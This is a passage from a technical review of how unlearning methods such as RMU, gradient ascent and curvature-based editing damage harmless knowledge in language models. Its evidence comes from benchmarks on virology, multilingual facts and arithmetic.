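Overall MMLU scores fell by only one or two points, but two of the three models did no better than guessing on virology. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr-7B's losses in virology and computer security would lower its average by 0.8 points, which is most of its one-point fall.

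Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much", including introductory virology, and attributed this partly to using Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because the model relearned the hazardous material from similar text. A developer may therefore have trouble finding text that preserves vaccine knowledge without also restoring some of the hazardous knowledge.

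They also suggested giving approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the original model. That would help professionals but not a student with a question about influenza.

### Looking for knowledge holes

MMLU at least has a virology section, but a removal can also damage harmless knowledge that no benchmark covers. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, call this kind of loss a knowledge hole. A question reveals a hole if it meets four conditions:

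1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition is meant to separate unintended losses from intended ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that take images as well as text.

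Ko and colleagues tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They took 200 passages from the biology forget set and had a language model write five general-knowledge questions about the terms in each, such as "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" Another model, GPT-4o mini, then removed unclear questions and any that the forget set could help answer, leaving 105 of the 1,000. GPT-4o mini also graded the free-text answers from 1 to 10.

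The average score on these adjacent questions fell from 7.85 to 4.50. The RMU model got the lowest possible score on 48 of the 105 (45.7%), usually because its answer was incomplete or gibberish. The original model never scored that low. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

The 4.50 average is also misleading. If 48 answers scored 1, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, close to the original model's score. So the RMU model seems to have answered some questions almost normally and broken down completely on others. A multiple-choice test can easily miss these breakdowns, because the evaluator only checks which of four letters is most probable and the model never has to write a sentence.

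The adjacent questions cover only terms from the forget set. To search more widely, Ko and colleagues trained another language model, which they call the policy, to write questions that the unlearned model can't answer. Each round of training works like this:

1. The policy receives a seed question, either an adjacent question or a similar one based on the retain set, and writes a new question.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
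3. GPT-4o mini sets a reward. An invalid question earns 0, and a valid question with a gibberish answer earns 10. Other valid questions earn more when the answer is worse.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights so that it becomes more likely to write questions that earn high rewards.

The policy could keep collecting the top reward by repeating one successful question. To prevent this, Ko and colleagues added bonuses for questions that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. They kept the 1,627 questions that earned the full reward and filtered them for validity and overlap, which left 359. Removing near-duplicates and trimming the set further left 75. The original model averaged 7.75 on these questions. The RMU model averaged 1.04 and received the lowest score on 74 of the 75 (98.7%).

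They also tested three other methods on a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a forget set of 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. NPOGD combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set, and training on harmful prompts paired with irrelevant answers.

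| Method | MMLU (%) | Adjacent score (out of 10) | Lowest score, adjacent questions | Lowest score, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

All three Mistral models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, probably because Ko and colleagues used its questions as the retain set. A developer who relied on that score would have thought the removal had improved the models.

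For these three methods, the search found failures on everyday subjects, such as how to tell whether a mushroom is edible or how to catch a butterfly. For RMU, the questions from the search were still mostly about viruses and vaccines. RMU may therefore have caused the most confined damage of the four, even though it has the highest percentage in the last column.

### What the 98.7% figure measures

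Ko and colleagues kept a searched question only if the RMU model had already failed it completely, so the 98.7% figure does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. When retested, the model would fail nearly all the questions selected this way, however many other questions it could still answer.

The figure mostly shows that the failures still counted as failures when GPT-4o mini graded the answers on the ordinary scale. They might not have, since only 15% of newly found questions got the lowest score in one of the repair experiments described below. The search is also good evidence of holes in the RMU model's knowledge, because it found dozens of ordinary questions about viruses and vaccines that the original model could answer and the RMU model could not.

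The 45.7% figure is closer to a real failure rate because Ko and colleagues did not choose the adjacent questions for being hard for the RMU model. With 105 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. It also applies only to questions about terms from research papers on viruses and similar subjects, which most people rarely ask about. *RippleBench* (2025) covers topics at many distances from the removed material.

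Another concern is that GPT-4o mini filtered the questions, set the rewards and graded the final answers, so any blind spot it has would affect all three steps. This probably matters little for the worst answers. When asked how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment, the RMU model produced a string of broken words that any grader would have failed. But GPT-4o mini could more easily miss a factual error in a fluent answer, so the scores may understate milder damage.

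Ko and colleagues tried other graders only for LLMU, in a version that updated all the model's weights. They repeated the unlearning with three random seeds and had three OpenAI models grade the answers. The average drop on the adjacent questions was 2.1 or 2.2 points, depending on the grader, but the scores after unlearning had a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. The choice of grader therefore mattered much less than chance differences between runs. The RMU results come from a single trained model, and another run might have done noticeably more or less damage.

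### Deciding which virology is harmless

The fourth condition for a knowledge hole is hard to apply to biology. Ko and colleagues discarded about nine in ten of their biology questions, they think because research papers contain so much harmless text. A paper about making a virus more dangerous may also explain how the immune system works. A question about the immune system would then fail the fourth condition even though a model should keep that knowledge, so the filter probably misses some real damage.

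Li and colleagues also intended some losses that a biologist might object to. Their benchmark includes questions about viral vectors, which gene therapy depends on, because they thought widespread public access to this information would bring little benefit and could do harm. If a model can no longer explain viral vectors, a gene therapy researcher would call that collateral damage, even though Li and colleagues intended it.

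Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give the example of asking a model whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but it is also botulinum toxin, which someone could use as a weapon. They conclude that it is unclear how a good unlearned model should answer.

The MMLU virology score has the same problem. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that if questions meant to test retained knowledge overlap with the removed material, a successful removal should make the model worse at them. Some of Zephyr-7B's fall from 52.4% to 25.9% may therefore be the expected result of a clean removal, although Li and colleagues themselves considered the fall excessive.

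The forget set does not define the boundary either. *SHRED* (2026) tested the assumption that models learned the answers to WMDP questions from the papers in the forget set, and found that it "holds only weakly". For 92.9% of the biology questions, at least one keyword from the right answer appeared in those papers, but many of the matches were coincidental. Even with a retrained reference, someone would have to decide whether the missing knowledge was worth keeping.

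### Harmless questions with hazardous words in them

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by adding hazardous words to a plainly harmless question. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer remained, and the new option was usually easy to rule out, so the unedited Zephyr-7B generally did better than before. The RMU version's overall accuracy dropped by 28%, close to the level of guessing.

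Hu and colleagues ran the same test with various terms from the forget set. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization barely changed. So not all unlearning methods have this weakness.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. With the added question, the original Zephyr-7B scored 55.9% and the RMU version 29.5%. Without it, the RMU version scored 56.5%. In one example, the RMU version correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

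The RMU model clearly still contained knowledge of chlorophyll. RMU training had changed it to produce scrambled activations for text about hazardous biology, and the attention modules can carry that disturbance to the rest of the prompt. This could also explain why Ko and colleagues found that the model either answered almost normally or broke down. A single mention of a dangerous virus in a long document might spoil the model's answers about everything else in it.

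Other methods seem to have trouble when a prompt contains two separate questions. Hu and colleagues paired each hazardous question with a harmless one, such as one about Euler's theorem in number theory. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question appeared in the unlearned model's reply. For five methods, not including RMU, this overlap was 69% to 84% lower than when they asked the harmless question alone. Some of this drop may be normal, because the original model would also word its answer differently when answering two questions at once, and they give no figure for that.

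### Attempts at repair

An obvious remedy is to find the holes and train the model on them. Ko and colleagues tried this with the LLMU model, so their results may not apply to RMU or to biology. Before the repairs, the model did not give harmful help on any of the 50 requests in the forget set.

The researchers first trained the unlearned model further on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised its adjacent score from 3.45 to 7.49, but the model again gave harmful help on 10% of the requests. A second version, trained to match the original model's answer probabilities, gave harmful help on 90%, so this repair mostly undid the removal. New searches found more failures in both versions. The first version received the lowest score on 65.5% of the new questions, and the second on 15.0%.

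They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, for three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the damage did not steadily shrink. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%. The 8.1% result overstates the improvement, because 100 of the 161 adjacent questions were in the retain set. Even on the 600 searched questions they had added to the retain set, the average score rose only from 1.1 to 2.2.

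After each round, a new search found questions on which the model got the lowest score 87% to 95% of the time. Because the search selects for failure, these percentages show that the model still had holes, but not whether it had fewer than before.

Stopping earlier might have prevented more damage than any of these repairs. Ko and colleagues trained the model until it gave no harmful help, which took 740 steps. At step 600, it gave harmful help on 2 of the 50 requests (4%), and only 0.6% of its adjacent answers got the lowest score. By step 740, 38.5% of its adjacent answers did. Nearly all of the damage to adjacent knowledge therefore happened while training was eliminating the last two harmful answers. The model already had some damage at step 600, since the search could find holes there too. A developer worried about biological weapons also might not accept even a few harmful answers.

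Ko and colleagues recommend predicting which harmless knowledge the removal could damage and protecting it beforehand. *PreUnlearn* (2026) examines which forget sets are likely to cause such damage.

RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. Ling and colleagues' method, RA², instead pulls them toward nearby activations from ordinary text. When the researchers reversed this pull in an experiment on Zephyr-7B, the model lost about as much hazardous knowledge and its MMLU score hardly changed, but its accuracy on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one fell from 43.0% to 24.0%.

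RA² is still only a partial solution. In the main comparison on Zephyr-7B, it scored 42.2% on those questions, better than RMU's 29.5% but well below the original model's 55.9%. The original Qwen3-8B, a newer model, scored 73.0%, compared with 50.6% after RA² and 44.5% after RMU. RMU also cut Qwen3-8B's ordinary MMLU score from 72.9% to 57.3%, a loss large enough to show in the average.

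## How damage spreads outward from the removed material

Ko and colleagues found knowledge holes both close to the removed material and far from it. But they kept only the questions a model failed, so their search could not show how quickly damage fades with distance. To measure that, researchers have to test the same altered model on text at several distances from the forget set.

### Perplexity at three distances

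*PreUnlearn* did this with Wikipedia passages, which the researchers sorted into ten topics by meaning. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic and removed each of the 100 sets from a fresh copy of the original model. They measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. They ran the experiment on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely.

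In all six combinations, average damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on other topics. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama. The researchers also gave this model a multiple-choice quiz based on the passages, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions.

| Test material | Perplexity multiplied by | Damage ratio | Quiz score before (%) | Change (points) |
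|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1 | 61.4 | −9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 0.81 | 57.9 | −3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 0.54 | 59.0 | −2.9 |

The damage ratio compares the harm to some other text with the harm to the forget set:

damage ratio = ln(perplexity after / before, other text) / ln(perplexity after / before, forget set)

The logarithm turns each rise in perplexity into a rise in average loss per token. Loss rose by ln 5.20, or 1.65 nats, on the forget set and by ln 3.80, or 1.34 nats, on other text about the same topic. The ratio for the same topic is therefore 1.34 / 1.65, or 0.81. For other topics it is 0.88 / 1.65, or 0.54. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means loss rose as much on the other text as on the forget set. These ratios come from the averages in the table, so they may differ somewhat from the average of the 100 separate ratios.

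By this measure, gradient ascent was poorly targeted, because it damaged unrelated topics more than half as much as the forget set. The removal was also incomplete, as the model still answered 52.1% of the questions about the forget set correctly.

Perplexity is much more informative when split by distance from the removed topic. A single score that weighted all ten topics equally would have risen about 2.5 times, without showing that the damage was concentrated around the removed topic.

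The ratio also allows a fairer comparison between methods. Negative preference optimization and UNDIAL did much less damage than gradient ascent, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. However, the ratio becomes unreliable when a removal is very weak. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, the denominator is only 0.049, and an error of 0.01 nats in the loss on the other text would change the ratio by 0.2.

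*RippleBench* measures distance in finer steps. It takes 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each. For influenza B virus, other flu viruses come first, rhinovirus comes between 50th and 100th, and lists of films appear after 500th. A language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, producing 352,961 different questions.

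All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B did the most damage near the removed topics, but the damage faded at different rates. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent that also uses a retain set, accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance. The same methods had shown little loss in earlier reports that scored them on MMLU.

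ELM's curve looked nearly the same on three other models, so its shape seems to depend mainly on the method. The amount of damage can still depend on the model. In *PreUnlearn*, the same gradient-ascent settings multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 5.20 in Llama and by 12.85 in Qwen.

*RippleBench* also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics. The researchers think the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. But the new questions may be more general, since they come from an encyclopedia while the WMDP questions test specialist knowledge. In that case, precisely removing the specialist knowledge would produce the same gap.

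Very low scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret. The right answer is C for 44% of the questions and D for 8%, so a broken model that always chose the same letter could score from 8% to 44%, depending on the letter.

### Predicting damage before a removal

Testing 100 removals takes a lot of computation, so *PreUnlearn* also examined whether developers could predict the damage ratio in advance. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, the researchers calculated 80 features, such as passage length and vocabulary variety. They also turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings of the two sets. They fitted three kinds of statistical model to predict the ratio from these features.

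The most useful feature was the distance between the centers of the two sets of embeddings. The farther apart the centers were, the less damage the removal did. On a topic left out of the fitting, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) explained 50% to 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the removal method.

The choice of statistical model sometimes mattered a lot. For gradient ascent on Qwen, a simple linear model explained 75% of the variation on the new topic, while a more elaborate one explained only 26%. A developer would not know beforehand which model to trust.

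To decide which removals to check most carefully, a developer only needs the predictions to rank the risks correctly. It is unclear how well they do this. The paper's text gives rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 for gradient ascent and UNDIAL, but one of its tables gives 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama in what appears to be the same test. The method also has to learn from removals the developer has already made (90 in this study), so it would mostly help someone who makes many similar removals. The researchers did not test it on RMU.

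### Comparison with a retrained model

All these results compare the altered model with the original, which can make proper forgetting look like damage. Suppose a developer removes half the photographs of couches from an image classifier's training data. Any model trained on fewer photographs of couches will be worse at recognizing them. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) therefore compare the altered model with one retrained without the removed data, and count a loss as collateral damage only if the retrained model doesn't have it.

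The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The retrained model recognized only 47.4% of the removed couch photographs, because it was not trained on them. Unlearning should aim for that figure, and a method that pushed it to zero would have removed too much. The table shows the percentage of other photographs that each model recognized.

| Model | All retained photos | All new photos | Retained couches | New couches |
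|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random teacher | 99.4 | 70.5 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the removed examples. Its overall scores are within a point of the retrained model's, but its scores fell 25 points on the retained couches and nearly 18 on new ones.

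Dolgova and Stich also worked out why neighbors suffer most, using linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each example is a vector x, and the model's prediction is the dot product of x with a weight vector θ. Gradient ascent on a forgotten example x_f moves θ along the direction of x_f. If θ moves by δ × x_f, the prediction for another example x_q shifts by δ × (x_q · x_f). The dot product x_q · x_f measures how much the two examples overlap. Because the loss is the square of the error, the damage depends on the square of the overlap:

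excess loss ≈ (x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²

The excess is relative to the retrained model. The approximation improves as the training set grows. σ² is the variance of the random noise in the data. The factor c is the same for every x_q and equals ((1 + 2ηL)^T − 1)² / L², where η is the step size, T is the number of steps and L is the squared length of x_f.

Suppose the forgotten example is (1, 0) and a retained one is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so the squared overlap is 0.36. After ten steps of size 0.05, c is (1.1¹⁰ − 1)², or about 2.54, and the excess loss is about 0.9σ². An example of the same length with an overlap of 0.2 would have a ninth of that excess loss, and one at right angles to the forgotten example would have none.

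The number of steps matters even more. After 20 steps, the excess loss on the first retained example is about 11.8σ², 13 times as much as after ten. Something similar may have happened to Ko and colleagues' model, in which nearly all the damage to adjacent knowledge came late in training.

Language models are not linear, but they seem to follow the same general pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set changed most after unlearning. The pattern also appears in image generators, where *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that methods strong enough to erase "horse" visibly spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras.

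Dolgova and Stich show why training on the retained data as well doesn't fully prevent this damage when the removal gives forgotten examples random labels. With the same two vectors, suppose the retained example (0.6, 0.8) should get a score of 2, where positive scores mean "yes" and negative ones "no". A model retrained on that example alone would have the weights (1.2, 1.6), the smallest that give the right score. The unlearned model also has to give the forgotten example a score of 0, because random labels are "yes" half the time, so its weights are (0, 2.5) instead.

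Both models give the retained example a score of 2, so a test on the retained data would show no difference between them. But a new example halfway between the retained and forgotten examples, (0.8, 0.4), gets 1.6 from the retrained model and 1.0 from the unlearned one. Training on retained data corrects the scores of the examples it includes, but a new example that partly resembles the forgotten material can still get the wrong score.

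The last two rows of the table show this effect. In both, the researchers trained on all the retained photographs and used a small second network, the teacher, to label the removed couches. When the teacher had learned from random retained photographs, the resulting model scored 2.1 points below the retrained model on retained couches and 12.0 points below it on new ones. Training the teacher on the photographs most similar to the removed ones reduced the gap on new couches to 6.6 points. The theory does not explain every result. Ordinary random labels lowered the score on retained couches by 11.4 points but did no measurable harm on new ones.

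The researchers decide how many similar photographs the teacher needs by applying one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model and checking which photographs it affects most. This resembles stimulation mapping in using a small, temporary disturbance to find what a larger one would harm. It also works without a retrained model.

### Models that keep subjects apart

If damage depends on overlap, a model that represents biology separately from other subjects should lose less in those subjects when a developer removes biology. Researchers often call shared representations "entangled". *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) varied the data and found that unlearning was harder when the forget and retain sets were more entangled. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model instead.

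The experiment used six small language models, each with 254 million weights, trained on the same English Wikipedia text. Each of a model's 16 layers had a small group of components reserved for biology. During some training steps, text about biology changed only the reserved components, and a tenth of the other text passed through the model with those components switched off. One model had no such steps, and the others had them for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. On three measures of entanglement, biology became more separate as the share of these steps rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

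The researchers then removed biology from all six models with three methods, which had no information about the reserved components. They compared the models at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 nats in the loss on biology:

- **Weighted gradient ascent**, which pushes hardest on the words the model predicts most confidently, did about a quarter as much damage to retained subjects in the least entangled models as in the ordinary one.
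- **RMU** also did about a quarter as much damage, though it did very little in any of the models. The model with 20% special training did about as well as the least entangled ones, which doesn't fit the trend.
- **Weight divergence regularization**, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, did about 1.3 times less damage. The margins of error overlapped, so this difference may be noise.

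The researchers also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, fields close to biology that none of the methods tried to protect. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the least entangled models. RMU showed no clear pattern.

This is good evidence that a model's internal structure affects collateral damage, but entanglement may not be the only cause. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method could have changed other properties of the models. For example, it is designed to concentrate biology in a few components, which alone might make the subject easier to remove. Developers also can't use this method on a finished model, because they would have to decide before training which subjects to separate.

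### Damage in other languages

Facts can be far apart in language as well as in topic. Removing a fact in English, for example, may not affect its Bengali translation in the same way. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on facts about recent events, written in ten languages. They paired each fact to remove with a similar one to keep, such as a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm from 2024. They then removed the target facts in one language at a time, using a retain set in that language only.

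Before the removal, the model gave exactly correct answers to about 70% of questions about the facts it was meant to keep. After negative preference optimization, it still got 68% right in the language used for the removal, but only 28% on average in the other nine languages. A reference model that had learned only the facts to keep averaged 70% across all ten languages, so the loss was collateral damage. A developer who tested only in the language used for the removal would have missed nearly all of this damage.

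Comparison with the reference model also showed excessive forgetting. The reference model had never been taught the removed facts, yet it answered 7% of the questions about them correctly, whereas the unlearned model answered fewer than 1% correctly in the language used for the removal.

Belebele, a general reading test given in all ten languages, did not reliably detect the damage. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to make the model forget facts in one language and keep them in the others. Gradient ascent lowered the model's Belebele score only from 81% to 79%, but its score on the facts to keep, in the language of the removal, fell from 79% to 3%. Belebele supplies the passage that contains each answer, so a model can do well without remembering anything, much as H.M. could on an intelligence test. In the first experiment, by contrast, negative preference optimization preserved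 the facts to keep well in the language of the removal but cut the Belebele score from 81% to 57%.

Forgetting also spread unevenly between languages. With a method that combines gradient ascent and training on the retain set, removing facts in English almost eliminated them in Bengali too, but removing them in Bengali left much of the knowledge in English.

Other researchers have found less spread. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, removing facts in English lowered the score on those facts by 93 points in English but only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) removed facts about two fictional authors from Aya-Expanse-8B and found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language used for the removal. These studies used different models, facts and training settings, so it is hard to say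 why their results differ from those of Shao and colleagues.

Side effects can spread to other languages even when the forgetting stays in one. Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary web text after removals in each of ten languages. In four cases, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one targeted. Removals in English and French did the most harm to Indonesian, and a removal in Korean did the most harm to Japanese.

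Forgetting tended to spread more between languages with similar grammar, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 across the three methods tested. This modest relationship accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Forgetting can also spread between similarly phrased questions within one language. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier evidence that making a model forget when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born can affect its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" A test that measured distance only by topic would place those two questions far apart.

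## Removing memorized text and losing arithmetic

Collateral damage is usually worst near the removed topic, but an edit can also damage skills unrelated to its target. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire tried to stop a language model from reciting passages of its training text. Their edit removed most of the recitation but also made the model much worse at arithmetic.

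### How the edit finds memorized text

The method uses the curvature of the loss to find parts of the weights that matter to very few texts, without training on a list of passages to forget. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit that another falls. In a trained model, a small step of size s in some direction raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × s². The weights can therefore move much further in a low-curvature direction than in a high-curvature one before the loss rises noticeably.

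Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorized passages, because exact recall breaks easily when the weights change. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, one direction in weight space affects only a single memorized passage and has a curvature of 100 there. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every text. The average curvature is 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second, so the memorization direction looks flatter.

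Nobody can measure the curvature in every direction of a large model, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) on one weight matrix W at a time:

1. The researchers run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. They record the vectors that enter W and the gradients at its output, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each output number.
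2. From the inputs, they calculate a set of input patterns v₁, v₂ and so on. Each has a score μ for its average squared strength in the text. From the gradients, they calculate output patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a score λ for how strongly the loss reacts to it.
3. They rewrite W as a sum of components. Component (i, j) responds to input pattern vⱼ by producing output pattern uᵢ, and its curvature is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ.
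4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these add up to 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the λ scores are 3 and 1 and the μ scores are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone makes up 60% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and publicly available training text. They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. They chose these settings by trying many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorized, so the method still needed some examples of memorized text.

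### Recitation and perplexity

The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, produced the next 48 exactly. They also collected famous quotations that the model could finish word for word. For comparison they used BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024). This method learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a forget set but still predicts other text well. They also tried a simpler edit that uses no text and ranks a matrix's components by their singular values, which measure how strongly the components amplify their inputs.

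| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The curvature edit did less harm than BalancedSubnet by one aggregate metric and more by another. It raised perplexity on general text by 20%, compared with 24% for BalancedSubnet. But it changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens more, with a similarity score of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for BalancedSubnet, where 1 means no change.

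The two methods differed most on the quotations, which neither had used in training or tuning. Merullo and colleagues count the curvature edit's wider suppression as a success. However, their appendix describes the quotations as a check on whether a method can "preserve non-target knowledge", and by that standard BalancedSubnet did better. After the curvature edit, the model repeated "toil and trouble" instead of continuing "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*.

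### Losses by task

The team then ran a wide range of tests on the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of them.

| Test | Main requirement | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
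| TriviaQA with source text | Finding facts in a text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA with the key fact | Using a given fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | Logic | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

TriviaQA gives the clearest evidence that the edited model lost some of its factual knowledge. Its score fell 13.2 points when it had to answer from memory, but only 4.0 when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The smaller drop shows that the model could still read and answer questions.

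Removing memorized text reduced accuracy more on rarer kinds of fact. On a test of 26 kinds of relation, the model's overall score fell from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to its original level, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. The ranking from rare to common is rough, because the researchers took it from an older model with different training data.

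The arithmetic loss was also narrow. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and wrote out the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, and the edited model answered 220.

The evidence that logic improved is weaker. The Boolean test has 250 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.6 points if we treat the scores as independent samples. A gain of 4.8 points could easily be chance. Scores on a harder, seven-object version of logical deduction fell by 2.4 points.

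Merullo and colleagues also give an example of improved Boolean reasoning, in which the model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answers "False", but it groups the terms in the wrong order and evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It reaches the right answer only because the last step, "and False", gives false either way.

Both logic tests and the multistep arithmetic test belong to BigBench-Hard, a set of 27 tasks. The average score across the set fell less after the curvature edit (2.4 points) than after BalancedSubnet (3.6 points), even though the arithmetic score fell by 17.6 points after the curvature edit and only 2.0 after BalancedSubnet. About three-fifths of the curvature edit's average loss came from two tasks, multistep arithmetic and counting the objects in a list.

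### Why arithmetic suffered

To explain the pattern, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different tasks activate the high- and low-curvature directions in the edited layers. Memorized text activated the low-curvature directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did. By this measure, simple sums and TriviaQA questions were closer to memorized text, while OpenBookQA and Boolean questions were closer to ordinary text.

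This matches the losses, but the researchers plot only four tasks and give no correlation coefficient. With four tasks, the two that use the low-curvature directions most would also be the two most damaged one time in six by chance. The drop in scores after the edit is stronger evidence that arithmetic depends on the deleted components, but neither result shows what those components do.

The model may have memorized the answers to many sums, as people memorize multiplication tables, or it may calculate them with machinery that few other tasks use. In the example with 1,000 texts, a direction that supported addition in only a few texts would look almost as flat as one that held a single memorized passage.

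Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, including Merullo, found machinery of this kind in another model, Llama-3.1-8B (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's feed-forward module, to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". This is calculation, so a skill can depend on a tiny part of a model without being memorized. But the researchers did not measure the curvature of these components or try deleting them with the curvature edit.

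In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why the edit could remove useful skills. They show that in a simple linear model, a useful feature with too weak a signal becomes mixed with the directions that hold memorized noise, so deleting the low-curvature directions removes both. In small image classifiers, they found that the separation between useful features and memorization varied between layers. With 45 directions in the first layer, the model had nearly full accuracy on real photographs but recognized fewer than 30% of the random images it had memorized. In the last layer, they found no separation.

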